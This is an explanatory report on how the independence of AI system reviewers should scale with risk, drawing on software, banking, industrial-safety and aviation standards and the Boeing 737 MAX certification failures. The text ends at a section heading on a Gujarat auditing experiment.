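# Independent evaluation and monitoring of AI systems: how the independence of reviewers should rise with risk

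## Who reviews an AI system, at which stage, and why risk should matter

Independent evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that people whom its developer does not control test, audit or monitor it. Evaluators look for harm that the system might cause. For example, a hiring tool may reject qualified women, a medical alarm may miss sick patients, or a general-purpose model may help someone build a weapon. Developers do much of the evaluation themselves, but separate departments of the same company, hired firms, non-profit organisations and government agencies do it too. A reviewer is any person or body that does this work. A good review gives someone outside the project assurance, which is justified confidence that a claim about the system is true.

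As a rule of thumb, many assurance frameworks call for reviewers to be more independent of the developer when the possible harm is greater. Engineers of military software already worked this way in the early 1990s. For AI, at least a weak form of the idea has wide support. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, collected public comments on AI accountability and reported in *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024) that commenters generally wanted scrutiny to scale with risk. Most of those comments, however, concern how much checking a risky system should get. Who should do the checking is a separate question that needs its own argument.

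### The three parts of independence

Independence is the reviewer's freedom from the developer's influence. The usual way of dividing it comes from software engineering, where verification means checking that a product meets its specification and validation means checking that it serves its intended use. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) covers both in its technical standard IEEE 1012. An annex to the 2004 edition defines independence by three parameters (IEEE, 2005).

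Technical independence means that reviewers choose their own methods and make their own judgements. They took no part in building the software, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own test tools. If a second tool would cost too much, they may share the developer's, but they should first check it for faults that could hide faults in the product.

Managerial independence means that the reviewers belong to an organisation separate from both the developers and the programme's managers. The reviewers choose which parts of the system to examine, which techniques to use and what schedule to follow. They report their findings to developers and managers at the same time, without asking the developers' permission.

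Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the review budget. Otherwise, if a project runs late, the organisation can spend the review money on the overrun.

A reviewer can have one kind of independence without the others. According to the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the director of the centre, outside the Space Shuttle programme's chain of command, but part of its money for work on the Shuttle's software came from the programme. An outside reviewer can also lack financial independence. Virginia Tech's *Independent Verification & Validation (IV&V)* rules require a third-party review of very high-risk computing projects at the university, and the development organisation pays for it. Researchers ran a field experiment in Gujarat to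 test how much it matters who pays the auditor.

IEEE grades five common arrangements on the three parts of independence. In the "classical" form, one organisation develops the system and a separate one reviews it, which makes independence rigorous on all three. In the "modified" form, the reviewers report to the main contractor, which weakens managerial independence. In the "integrated" form, they sit beside the developers to give quick feedback, which makes their view of the problem somewhat less fresh. "Internal" review, by other staff of the same company, is only conditionally independent on all three parts, and "embedded" review, by people working alongside the development group, is minimally independent.

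IEEE links independence to risk through the integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 that combines the severity of an error's consequences with the likelihood of the conditions that would bring it about. IEEE matches the classical form to level 4, where lives may be at stake, and the modified form to level 3. The annex is advisory, but regulations and standards that others impose on the project generally make classical review compulsory at level 4. The current edition, IEEE (2025), covers whole systems and hardware as well as software and still sets its requirements by integrity level.

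### From a colleague to a regulator

The closest reviewer of an AI system is a colleague of the people who built it. This colleague attends the same meetings, follows the same checklists and can report a fault within the hour, but has almost no independence. A separate team in the same company is more independent because it answers to a different manager, although the same executives set its budget. Internal audit is more independent still, because it reports to the board of directors rather than to the managers whose work it examines.

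The first reviewer outside the company is the customer. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool has its own staff, its own money and good reason to want a tool that works. A paid outside firm has no use for the product and has separate staff and managers, but the developer usually picks it, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. A non-profit or academic evaluator can get its funding from someone other than the developer. Its weakness is access, meaning what the reviewer may see and use: the product, the model's internals, documents, logs and staff. Unless the developer agrees to more, an academic gets only the access the public has. A regulator is funded by public money or a levy, and the law may entitle it to demand access that other reviewers have to request.

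The ranking is rough. The US Navy had one of its own laboratories write software for the Trident submarine programme and another review it, and the National Academies committee still counted that as classical independence. The laboratories had separate commands and budgets, which gave the reviewer the independence that a separate company would provide elsewhere.

The usual labels for reviewers are only a rough guide to their independence. First-party review is done by the developer, second-party review by a customer or user, and third-party review by a body that is neither. But *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, follows writers who call any reviewer under contract to the developer a second party, and it notes that the line between second and third parties is blurred. The survey's practical tests are better guides than the labels: who decides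 which systems are reviewed, who chooses the questions, who decides what is published, and whether the reviewer hopes for a long relationship with the company or others like it. A hired firm that is free to publish whatever it finds could pass more of these tests than a university group bound by a confidentiality agreement.

### Independence inside a firm

Banks have worked for years on the problem of reviewers who share an employer with the developers. They use quantitative models to grant loans, price assets and set aside capital, and a wrong model can lose them a lot of money. In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on this risk, usually cited as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017 and includes the text in its *Supervisory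 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024).

Its central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. They need an incentive to find fault, the competence to do so and enough influence to have their findings acted on. Validators should therefore have had no part in developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passes. They should have explicit authority to take a problem to higher management, and a model with significant deficiencies should stay out of use, or run under very tight limits, until someone fixes them. Developers may do some of the validation work themselves if an independent party then reviews it critically and adds further checks. On this view, independence "is not an end in itself". Separate reporting lines support it, but the evidence for it is what happens in practice, such as a record of models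 that the bank changed because a validator objected.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin announced. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) keeps effective challenge and still calls for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", but it is looser in other respects. The 2011 guidance had banks review each model at least once a year, whereas the timing now depends on the model and its use. The agencies now state that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises its risk function. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although unsafe practices or breaches of law can still bring action. The guidance also excludes generative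 AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, so neither the repealed text nor the current one is a working precedent for reviewing these systems. The agencies planned to follow with a request for information on banks' use of both.

Canada's *Guideline E-23* (2025), by contrast, explicitly covers AI models. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) issued the guideline, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. Review must be independent of development, and the reviewers may be staff or objective outsiders. A higher risk rating brings more frequent and more thorough reviews, fuller documentation and a more senior person to approve the model, but it does not require the institution to use outside reviewers. Bank supervisors have thus made the intensity of review depend on risk, but they have largely not done the same for the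 reviewer's independence from the firm.

Many large companies describe their risk management as three lines of defence. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how an AI company might apply this model. The first line is the research and product managers, who are responsible for the risks they create. The second is specialists who help manage and monitor those risks and challenge the managers' practices. The third is internal audit, which gives the board an opinion on the other two. According to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), the chief risk officer reports how much risk there is, and the chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust that report. Bank supervisors divide the work similarly in SR 26-2, where internal audit judges whether the bank's validation of a model is sound but does not generally repeat it.

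In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% of respondents familiar with the scheme said that their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines reduce risk, and there is little research on internal audit alone. In one survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but this finding is only about perceptions. Critics add that second-line staff are too close to the people who earn the profits, often lack the skill to argue with them, and may not notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show. These are failures of managerial and technical independence, and making the second line a separate unit on an organisation chart does not fix them.

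### What a reviewer can find at each stage

A reviewer who arrives only at the end of a project will find some faults too late and miss others. OSFI's list covers a model from its rationale to its retirement. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Carnegie Mellon University, also begins by asking whether using AI would improve on present practice. Combined with the 2011 bank guidance, these lists give a reviewer the following things to look for and ask for.

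| Stage | Faults that a reviewer can find | Evidence that the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A system that solves the wrong problem or does worse than present practice | Statement of purpose; interviews with managers, designers and future users |
| Data and training | Inaccurate or unrepresentative data; bias that the model will reproduce | The data and their origin; training code; record of assumptions |
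| Testing before release | Errors; instability when inputs change slightly; failure under extreme conditions | The model itself; test plans and full results; the means to run new tests |
| Release decision | Known weaknesses accepted without safeguards or reasons | Review findings; risk rating; name and reasons of the person who approved |
| Operation | Declining accuracy; misuse; results worse than forecast | Logs; real outcomes; cases in which staff overrode the system |
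| Later changes | New faults; use beyond the original purpose | Change records; old and new versions run on the same cases |
| Retirement | Other systems that still rely on the retired one | List of dependencies; the archived model and its documents |

Kim and colleagues argue for starting early, because problems are then usually easier and cheaper to fix. In practice the timing varies, as their own trials show. One examined a tool for labelling business documents that a large private firm had already retired, and the other examined a housing allocation system that a public agency was still testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, and also asked for data, code, models and documentation. The lowest of their four overall grades is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". This is a sensible choice, because a refusal to share evidence then appears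 in the published results instead of going unreported. The trials are weak evidence that the method works, because the researchers who designed it also carried it out, and only two outside experts, both from large financial services companies, gave an opinion.

Some harms appear only once a system is in use, so it also needs post-deployment monitoring, the continued measurement of performance and harm in operation. According to the 2011 bank guidance, if staff often overrule a model and get better results by doing so, the model probably needs rebuilding. No test before release could have shown this. Monitoring can also trigger a new review. A trigger is a risk score, category or event that requires a more independent or a repeated review. The events OSFI lists include a new model, a modification, a breach of a performance threshold, a significant change in the data, and a scheduled date.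 Such events are harder to dispute than a risk score.

### Three reasons to raise independence with risk

The most familiar reason for independent review is conflict of interest. A developer that tests its own product gains from a pass, and NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) notes that organisations may judge themselves more forgivingly than outsiders would. Banks do rely heavily on in-house validators, but bank supervisors define model risk largely as a loss to the bank. A bank that silences its validators eventually bears the loss itself, so its directors have a selfish reason to protect them. When an AI system harms job applicants or patients, much of the loss falls on people with no say in how the developer is run, so its directors have less reason to protect internal reviewers.

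The conflict of interest grows with what the developer stands to lose from a bad result, such as a delayed launch, and not automatically with the risk. The two rise together when the most valuable product is also the most dangerous. That is plausible for the most capable AI models, but much less so for, say, a cheap tool that screens welfare claims.

Even if everyone were honest, reviewers could still share the developers' blind spots. IEEE warns that internal reviewers may miss an error because they share the assumptions or development environment that hid it from the developers. The National Academies committee worried that embedded reviewers would unconsciously approve a group's bad decisions. Both argue from experience and give no measurements, but simple arithmetic shows why shared blind spots could matter.

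Take two reviewers who each miss 40% of serious defects; the figures here are illustrative. If their errors are independent in the statistical sense, so that one reviewer's miss tells us nothing about the other's, both miss a given defect with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Now let their errors correlate, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they miss exactly the same defects. With miss rate *m* and correlation *r*, the chance that both miss is

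*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both reviewers miss a serious defect is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.28, so 28 of 100 get past the pair instead of 16. The second reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but catches only 12 of the 40 defects the first one missed when their misses are correlated, instead of 24. An outsider who shares none of the first reviewer's assumptions could add as much while catching only 30% of defects alone, since 0.4 × 0.7 is also 0.28.

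An outside firm that runs the developer's test suite, or the same public benchmarks, will miss many of the same problems as the developer, so their errors will still be correlated. This is why IEEE includes separate tools in its definition of technical independence. A reviewer who works for a different employer but uses the same methods as the developer may add little.

These two reasons favor outside review, but whether it is worth its price for a given system, such as a spam filter, depends on how much harm a missed defect would do. Suppose, again for illustration, that a system has a 0.05 probability of containing a serious defect. An inside reviewer would catch 60% of such defects and an outside reviewer 80%, but the outside reviewer costs $500,000 more. Outside review then lowers the chance that a defect gets through by 0.05 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.01. If the defect would do harm worth *H*,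 the expected saving is 0.01 × *H*, which equals the extra cost when *H* is $50 million. Below that figure, the inside reviewer is the better choice. For a system that could do $10 million of harm, outside review saves an expected $100,000, a fifth of its extra cost. At $500 million, the expected saving is $5 million, ten times the extra cost.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the outsider's advantage is 5 percentage points instead of 20, the threshold rises from $50 million to $200 million. If managers act on only half of what either reviewer finds, it doubles to $100 million, which illustrates the bank supervisors' point about influence. The calculation also counts harm to everyone, whereas a developer may expect to bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business. That developer would not choose the outsider on financial grounds until the total harm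 reached $500 million. Between $50 million and $500 million, outside review is worth having but the developer has no financial reason to buy it, so a legal duty can add the most in this range.

### Outsiders who know less, and developers who rate themselves

The calculation assumes that outsiders are better reviewers, which may often be false. IEEE acknowledges that internal reviewers know the system, and NTIA found in 2024 that internal evaluation of AI was more mature and robust than external evaluation, partly because internal evaluators had access to the relevant material. US Air Force representatives told the National Academies committee that the further reviewers were from daily development, the longer their findings took to reach it. The Federal Reserve warns that even a bank that buys a model may not receive the code, data or methodology behind it. Outside reviewers may also lack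 agreed standards, since the people Kim and colleagues interviewed described standards that were mostly internal and improvised.

If the outsider catches 50% of defects and the insider 60%, replacing the insider is a mistake at any level of harm, and the mistake grows with the harm. Higher stakes make the difference between the two reviewers matter more, whichever one is better, so they are not in themselves a reason to prefer the outsider.

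This argument is much stronger against replacing inside review than against adding to it. If the insider misses 40%, the outsider misses 50%, and their errors are unrelated, together they miss only 20%. That is the same gain of 20 percentage points as before, so at the same extra cost the outsider is still worth adding once the harm exceeds $50 million, despite being the weaker reviewer. The result depends on the errors being unrelated and on the outsider having enough access to catch 50%, so a rule that requires a more distant reviewer as risk rises should also give that reviewer more access.

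A harder problem is that whoever assigns the risk rating, usually the developer or the organisation using the system, has a reason to keep it low if a high rating brings the cost and delay of an outside review. Even methods designed in good faith leave room for this. In IEEE's grid, an error with catastrophic consequences and an "occasional" likelihood may be rated level 4 or level 3, and the choice can determine whether the system gets classical review or a weaker form. SR 26-2 lets banks themselves deem a model immaterial, after which they may do little more than list and monitor it. In the example above, a developer that put the possible harm at $40 million, when the true figure is $100 million, would skip a review that costs $500,000 and is worth $1 million.

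OSFI has two partial remedies. Its reviewers may challenge a model's risk rating, and the level of oversight depends on inherent risk, which is the risk before safeguards are counted. If it depended instead on residual risk, the risk left after planned safeguards, a developer could escape outside review by promising safeguards that no outsider had tested. Neither remedy covers a model that its owner has rated negligible from the start, because such a model can be exempt from the full process in which a reviewer could challenge the rating. OSFI asks only for a robust procedure to approve and track those exemptions. Lawmakers can close that gap more firmly by naming the risky uses themselves, or by setting triggers that an outsider can observe, such as a reported injury or a change of use, so that outside review no longer depends on the developer's own estimate.

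## Independence levels in industrial and aviation safety standards

IEC 61508, a standard for safety systems that depend on electronics or software, has tied the reviewer's independence to risk since the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published it in 1998. These systems monitor dangerous equipment and intervene when something goes wrong, for example by closing a valve when the pressure in a chemical reactor gets too high. Several industries, including chemicals, railways and machinery, have their own standards derived from or related to IEC 61508.

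*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes the dispute behind the standard. In the 1980s programmable controllers began to replace simple relays, and many safety engineers did not trust them. Software was harder to understand and check than wiring, its faults could stay hidden for a long time, people could change it too easily, and the profession had no accepted way of developing it. Critics now raise similar objections to machine learning. The industry responded by allowing software in safety systems if the developers followed a strict process and someone independent judged the result.

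### From a failure rate to an assessor

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliably a safety function must work. If the function has to act less than once a year on average, engineers measure its reliability by the probability that it fails when needed. If it acts more often, or all the time, they use the number of dangerous failures per hour. Each higher level cuts the permitted probability or rate by a factor of ten. The table lists Lundteigen's figures for each level beside the assessor that the current edition, from 2010, requires. The assessor requirements follow the explanation in *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page from the automation company Yokogawa.

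| SIL | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Least independent assessor allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Independent person |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Independent person, or a department in harder cases |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Independent department, or an organisation in harder cases |
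| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Independent organisation |

A risk analysis determines the SIL. Suppose the pressure in a reactor climbs dangerously once a year, and the owner will accept an explosion no more than once in 5,000 years. The shutdown function must then fail no more than once in 5,000 demands, a probability of 0.0002, which is SIL 3. If the analysts expect the pressure to climb only once in ten years, the function may fail once in 500 demands, a probability of 0.002, which is SIL 2. Whether a single independent colleague might be enough therefore depends on a tenfold difference in one estimate, which may be little more than the judgement of a few people in a workshop.

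*Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) adapts the formal definitions of the three kinds of assessor for the US government's mine safety research programme. An independent person takes no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from every department that does that work. An independent organisation is separate "by management and other resources" from whoever is responsible for the work.

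An independent organisation can be part of the developer's own company. Sammarco and Fries call it a "third party" but include divisions and subsidiaries of the developer's firm. According to a note in the draft standard that IEC (1997) circulated before the first edition, a company with a skilled and properly separate internal unit may be able to use that unit even where the table calls for an independent organisation. But a small firm may have to hire outsiders just to find an independent person. IEC has kept this position, and Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* reprints it for the company's customers.

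A separate person provides some technical independence, and a separate department adds some managerial independence. A separate organisation has its own management and resources, which comes closest to financial independence, but IEC's levels do not specify who pays for the assessment. Firms that sell assessments tend to describe the rule more strictly than IEC does. According to Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), high SILs require assessment that is independent of the development organisation itself, to protect against self-confirmation bias. Intertek sells that service, so it gains from the strict reading, but it also makes a useful observation from practice that many companies discover late in a project that their assessors are not independent enough, by which time those assessors are already inside the delivery team.

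The rule has become stricter in one respect. In the 1997 draft the levels were "highly recommended", and a company could choose a less independent assessor if it wrote down its reasons. In Yokogawa's copy of the 2010 table, they are the minimum required. But some industries that use the standard have not adopted the rule. In IEC 61511, the version for chemical plants and other process industries, independence does not depend on the SIL or on the consequences of failure, as Nunns, of the engineering company ABB, pointed out in *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain*. The mining version still calls for more independence at higher SILs, but only as a recommendation. It has only three levels, and at SIL 3, where a failure could threaten life, it recommends a department or a third party and advises against a lone independent person.

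### Who checks the analysis that sets the level

In IEC's scheme a company could try to avoid an outside assessor by analysing its way to a low SIL. IEC partly closes this gap with a second table. The SIL governs independence only while engineers design and build the safety system. For the other phases, including the hazard analysis that produces the SIL, independence depends on what would happen if the safety system failed when needed:

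| Typical consequence | Least independent assessor allowed |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person or department |
| Several deaths | Independent department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | Independent organisation |

In the reactor example, if an explosion could kill several people, at least an independent department has to judge the hazard analysis, even if the analysts expect the pressure to rise only rarely. The required level of independence doesn't depend on likelihood, which is usually the easiest part of a risk estimate to understate. The company can still understate the consequence, but it would have to claim that an explosion would kill at most one person, and outsiders can dispute that more easily.

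When a system performs several safety functions, the one with the highest SIL determines how independent the assessor must be for all of them. A company therefore cannot qualify for a less independent assessor by adding lower-risk functions to the system.

### When assessment takes place, and how deep it goes

IEC expects assessors to consider every phase of a system's life, from first concept to disposal, though they may cover several phases in one visit. But an assessment must take place before the hazards are present, which in a chemical plant means before start-up. If the system is later modified, the project returns to whichever earlier phase the change affects. Assessors must also follow up on the recommendations of the previous assessment.

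The process industries divide this work into five stages. Lundteigen counts two as mandatory, an assessment before start-up and another repeated during operation, perhaps every five years. The two during design are optional, though engineers often recommend them. The last takes place before dismantling. For mines, Sammarco and Fries highly recommend a follow-up every year at SIL 2 and every six months at SIL 3, by an assessor as independent as the original one.

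Under IEC's draft, assessors may question everyone involved in any phase and see all relevant information and equipment. The assessment also covers the tools that engineers used, such as the compilers that turn source code into a working program. In the mining version the assessor also chooses some of the tests and watches the staff run them. At the end the assessor recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. Nunns contrasts this with an audit, in which the auditor checks whether staff followed their procedures and need not decide whether the result is safe.

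An assessment can be brief. Lundteigen describes a typical one as a few days of preparation by one or two people, then one or two days of interviews on site, with spot checks of the main documents. That may be enough to find a missing analysis, but it is unlikely to reveal a subtle error in one that looks complete. Nunns reports that many qualified acceptances concern paperwork, such as key documents that the client never formally approved, or vague safety requirements that take the assessor a long time to trace. Assessors can also come under pressure, because project teams draw them into discussions of cost, schedule and how to fix what they have found. Nunns recommends a written code of conduct that allows assessors to give advice only if it cannot compromise their independence.

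None of this is measured evidence that more independent assessors prevent accidents. Sammarco and Fries describe safety standards as collections of lessons from deaths, injuries and near misses. Those lessons are a respectable basis for a rule, but they do not measure how much each added level of independence improves safety.

### Novelty and complexity

At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the company can choose between two levels of assessor independence. IEC lists the circumstances that make the higher level appropriate: little experience with similar designs, a more complex or more novel design, more novel technology, and a lack of standard design features. Sammarco and Fries add a lack of service history. If no standard for the industry determines the choice, the company must write down its reasons for choosing.

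The likely reasoning is that when a firm builds its fortieth pressure shutdown system, an inside assessor can check it against design rules based on what went wrong in the earlier ones. When the firm builds something new, no such rules exist, and the assessor has to rely on judgement. The developers' assumptions then matter most, and their colleagues are the people most likely to share them.

Nearly every item on the list applies to a machine-learning component. A neural network has millions or billions of parameters that no engineer wrote, its design changes from one generation to the next, and its service history is short. Under IEC's logic, a company that used one in a SIL 2 function would need an independent department to assess it, and a company that used one in a SIL 3 function would need an independent organisation. At SIL 1 novelty makes no difference, because the table requires only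 an independent person in every case. This is a weakness if the technology is so unfamiliar that the company may have assigned the wrong SIL.

Novelty also makes a competent outside assessor harder to find, because the people who understand a new technology best are often those building it. IEC requires assessors to be competent for the particular application, but in a young field a company may find nobody who is both competent and independent. Such people become easier to find as the technology matures, but by then the case for the extra step is weaker.

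For now the question is partly hypothetical, since in Lundteigen's reading the 2010 edition does not permit AI in safety functions at all, but that is about to change. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report from IEC and the International Organization for Standardization, describes how to use AI inside safety functions, how to use AI to develop safety functions, and how to use conventional safety functions to protect people from AI-controlled equipment. IEC's draft third edition clarifies how the standard applies to AI and adds an annex with requirements on levels of independence. BSI, the British standards body, has a copy of the draft that sorts AI software into classes. The standard covers class I directly, but covers class II only together with extra requirements from a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The part of that companion that gives examples of application,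 ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, was still a committee draft in April 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

### Aviation software: more checks by a second person

DO-178C, the main standard for software on board civil aircraft, lists objectives that a developer must meet, such as showing that the source code satisfies its detailed requirements. The software's level depends on the worst effect its failure could have, from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic and destroy the aircraft, to Level E, where it would not affect safety (*Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*). DO-178C is not a law, but EASA, the European aviation regulator, recognises it in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* as an acceptable way to satisfy its requirements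 if the applicant meets all the objectives for the assigned level.

Developers must meet some of these objectives "with independence". In DO-178C this means that an item is verified by someone other than its developer, or by a suitable tool. At Levels A and B, for example, a second person must confirm that the code meets its detailed requirements, while at Level C the programmer may do it. For quality assurance staff, independence also includes the authority to ensure that faults are corrected.

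Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, counts 62 objectives at Level C (8 requiring independence), 69 at Level B (21) and 71 at Level A (33). Another widely quoted count of the objectives requiring independence is 5 at Level C, 18 at Level B and 30 at Level A, with 2 at Level D. The two counts differ by three at each level they share, which suggests that they use different counting rules. The additional rigour at the higher levels consists mostly of having someone else check the same work, since the total number of objectives rises by only 15% from Level C to Level A, while the number that need a second person rises at least fourfold on either count.

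However, the second person may be a colleague at the next desk. As risk rises, DO-178C requires independent checks on more of the work, whereas IEC 61508 requires more distance between the assessor and the developer. The aviation standard can allow a reviewer so close to the developer because it is part of a larger system in which a government agency certifies the whole aircraft. The protection that system gives depends on how closely the agency looks and on whether the hazard rating that determines the software level is correct.

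### The Boeing 737 MAX

Both conditions failed for the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In each accident, a false reading from a single sensor caused the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function, to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how it handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

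In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed two signals, a high angle of attack and a high g-force, and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests had shown a handling problem at low speed too, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. These changes allowed MCAS to act in ordinary flight based on a reading from one sensor.

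Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee noted in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that Boeing therefore did not have to carry out the more rigorous failure analyses required for a "hazardous" rating. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing's test pilots had responded to unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator, but that Boeing had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause it. In the accidents, the false sensor reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the crews faced several alarms at once.

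Boeing in effect counted the pilots as a safeguard when it rated the remaining risk, but did not test that safeguard under the conditions in which it would have to work. The software did what it was specified to do, so a second person checking the code against its requirements, as DO-178C calls for, would have found no mismatch.

Boeing largely reviewed these assumptions itself. US law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate certification work, and Boeing had a unit of about 1,500 employees who could make findings on the agency's behalf. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw these first-party reviewers. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 and 2021 that the FAA concentrated on features it considered high-risk, such as the engines and landing gear, and that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system. The FAA did not review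 MCAS in detail until after the first crash. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA, concluded in October 2019 that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessments as the design changed, and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently.

The novelty of MCAS should have triggered closer review, but Boeing had a reason to play it down. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees worried that describing MCAS as a new function could bring more certification work and pilot training, according to minutes obtained by the House of Representatives' transport committee. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. The committee's September 2020 final report also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of responding Boeing staff with delegated authority said they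 had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA has a serious case for delegation. Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that doing all the certification work itself would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Manufacturers' engineers also know their own systems better than any government inspector could, and commercial flying became extremely safe while they did much of the certifying. A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound and should continue. The inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew Boeing had given MCAS more authority in 2016, but the agency's key certification engineers did not. This supports the FAA's defenders on one point, since more government reviewers would not have helped much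 if they too had failed to talk to each other.

Elwell's figures are a reason to keep some delegation, but a much weaker reason to delegate the riskiest judgements. In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress chose to keep those judgements inside the agency. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it. A manufacturer's managers face civil penalties for interfering with them, and the company must disclose safety-critical information about its flight-control systems. The FAA may not delegate the review of a system safety assessment until it has itself checked the assumptions about how people will respond, which is where the MCAS review failed.

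An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation but did not eliminate them. The FAA has also started withdrawing and restoring delegated authority. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and in September 2025 it let the company issue them again in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks.

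### What carries over to AI

The most useful part of IEC 61508 for AI may be the rule that someone independent checks the hazard analysis, with the degree of independence depending on the worst consequence. An outside test of a finished model cannot correct an earlier decision that a certain kind of harm was too unlikely to test for. The treatment of changes also applies to AI. If a company lets an AI agent send payments that it could previously only draft, the company has given the agent more authority, as Boeing did with MCAS, and the old safety assessment no longer covers it. The model's code may not have changed, so a rule that requires reassessment only for new software would miss this.

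The failure targets are much harder to carry over. Even for conventional software, nobody can confirm the strictest targets by testing. A tester who runs a system for *n* hours without a failure can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. To show fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the limit for SIL 4, the tester needs 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years. The standards therefore rely heavily on the development process and on people who check it.

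A popular AI model could reach that many interactions quickly, so the main difficulty is deciding what to count as a failure, not collecting enough data. It is clear whether a shutdown valve has closed, but reviewers may disagree about whether medical advice was harmful, and some failures are discovered months later or never. The calculation also assumes that future use will resemble the test, which is a poor assumption when users search for inputs that make the model misbehave.

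Lundteigen traces the exclusion of AI from the 2010 edition to a related problem. An assessor under IEC 61508 compares a system with an explicit specification, but a trained model has only an implicit one, in its training data. Reviewers cannot find design faults by reading its code in the usual way, its workings are hard to explain, and its behaviour may change when conditions differ from those in training. Even a fully independent organisation may therefore have nothing definite to compare such a system with when asked whether it meets its specification.

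One way around this, included in ISO/IEC's 2024 report, is to leave the AI outside the safety case and put a conventional safety system around it. A factory can let a neural network steer a robot arm and rely on a simple, separately assessed circuit to cut the power when a person steps too close. The circuit has a specification and a SIL, and the tables determine how independent its assessor must be. This works when the AI can cause harm only through a machine that can be switched off. It helps much less with a model that screens job applicants or answers questions about chemistry, where the harmful output is a decision or text.

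## An experiment in Gujarat on who chooses and pays the auditor

IEC 61508 specifies how separate an assessor must be from the developer, but not who pays for the assessment. In most industries, the company under review chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test what happens when the company neither chooses nor pays its auditor (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

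### Audits that cost less than the measurements

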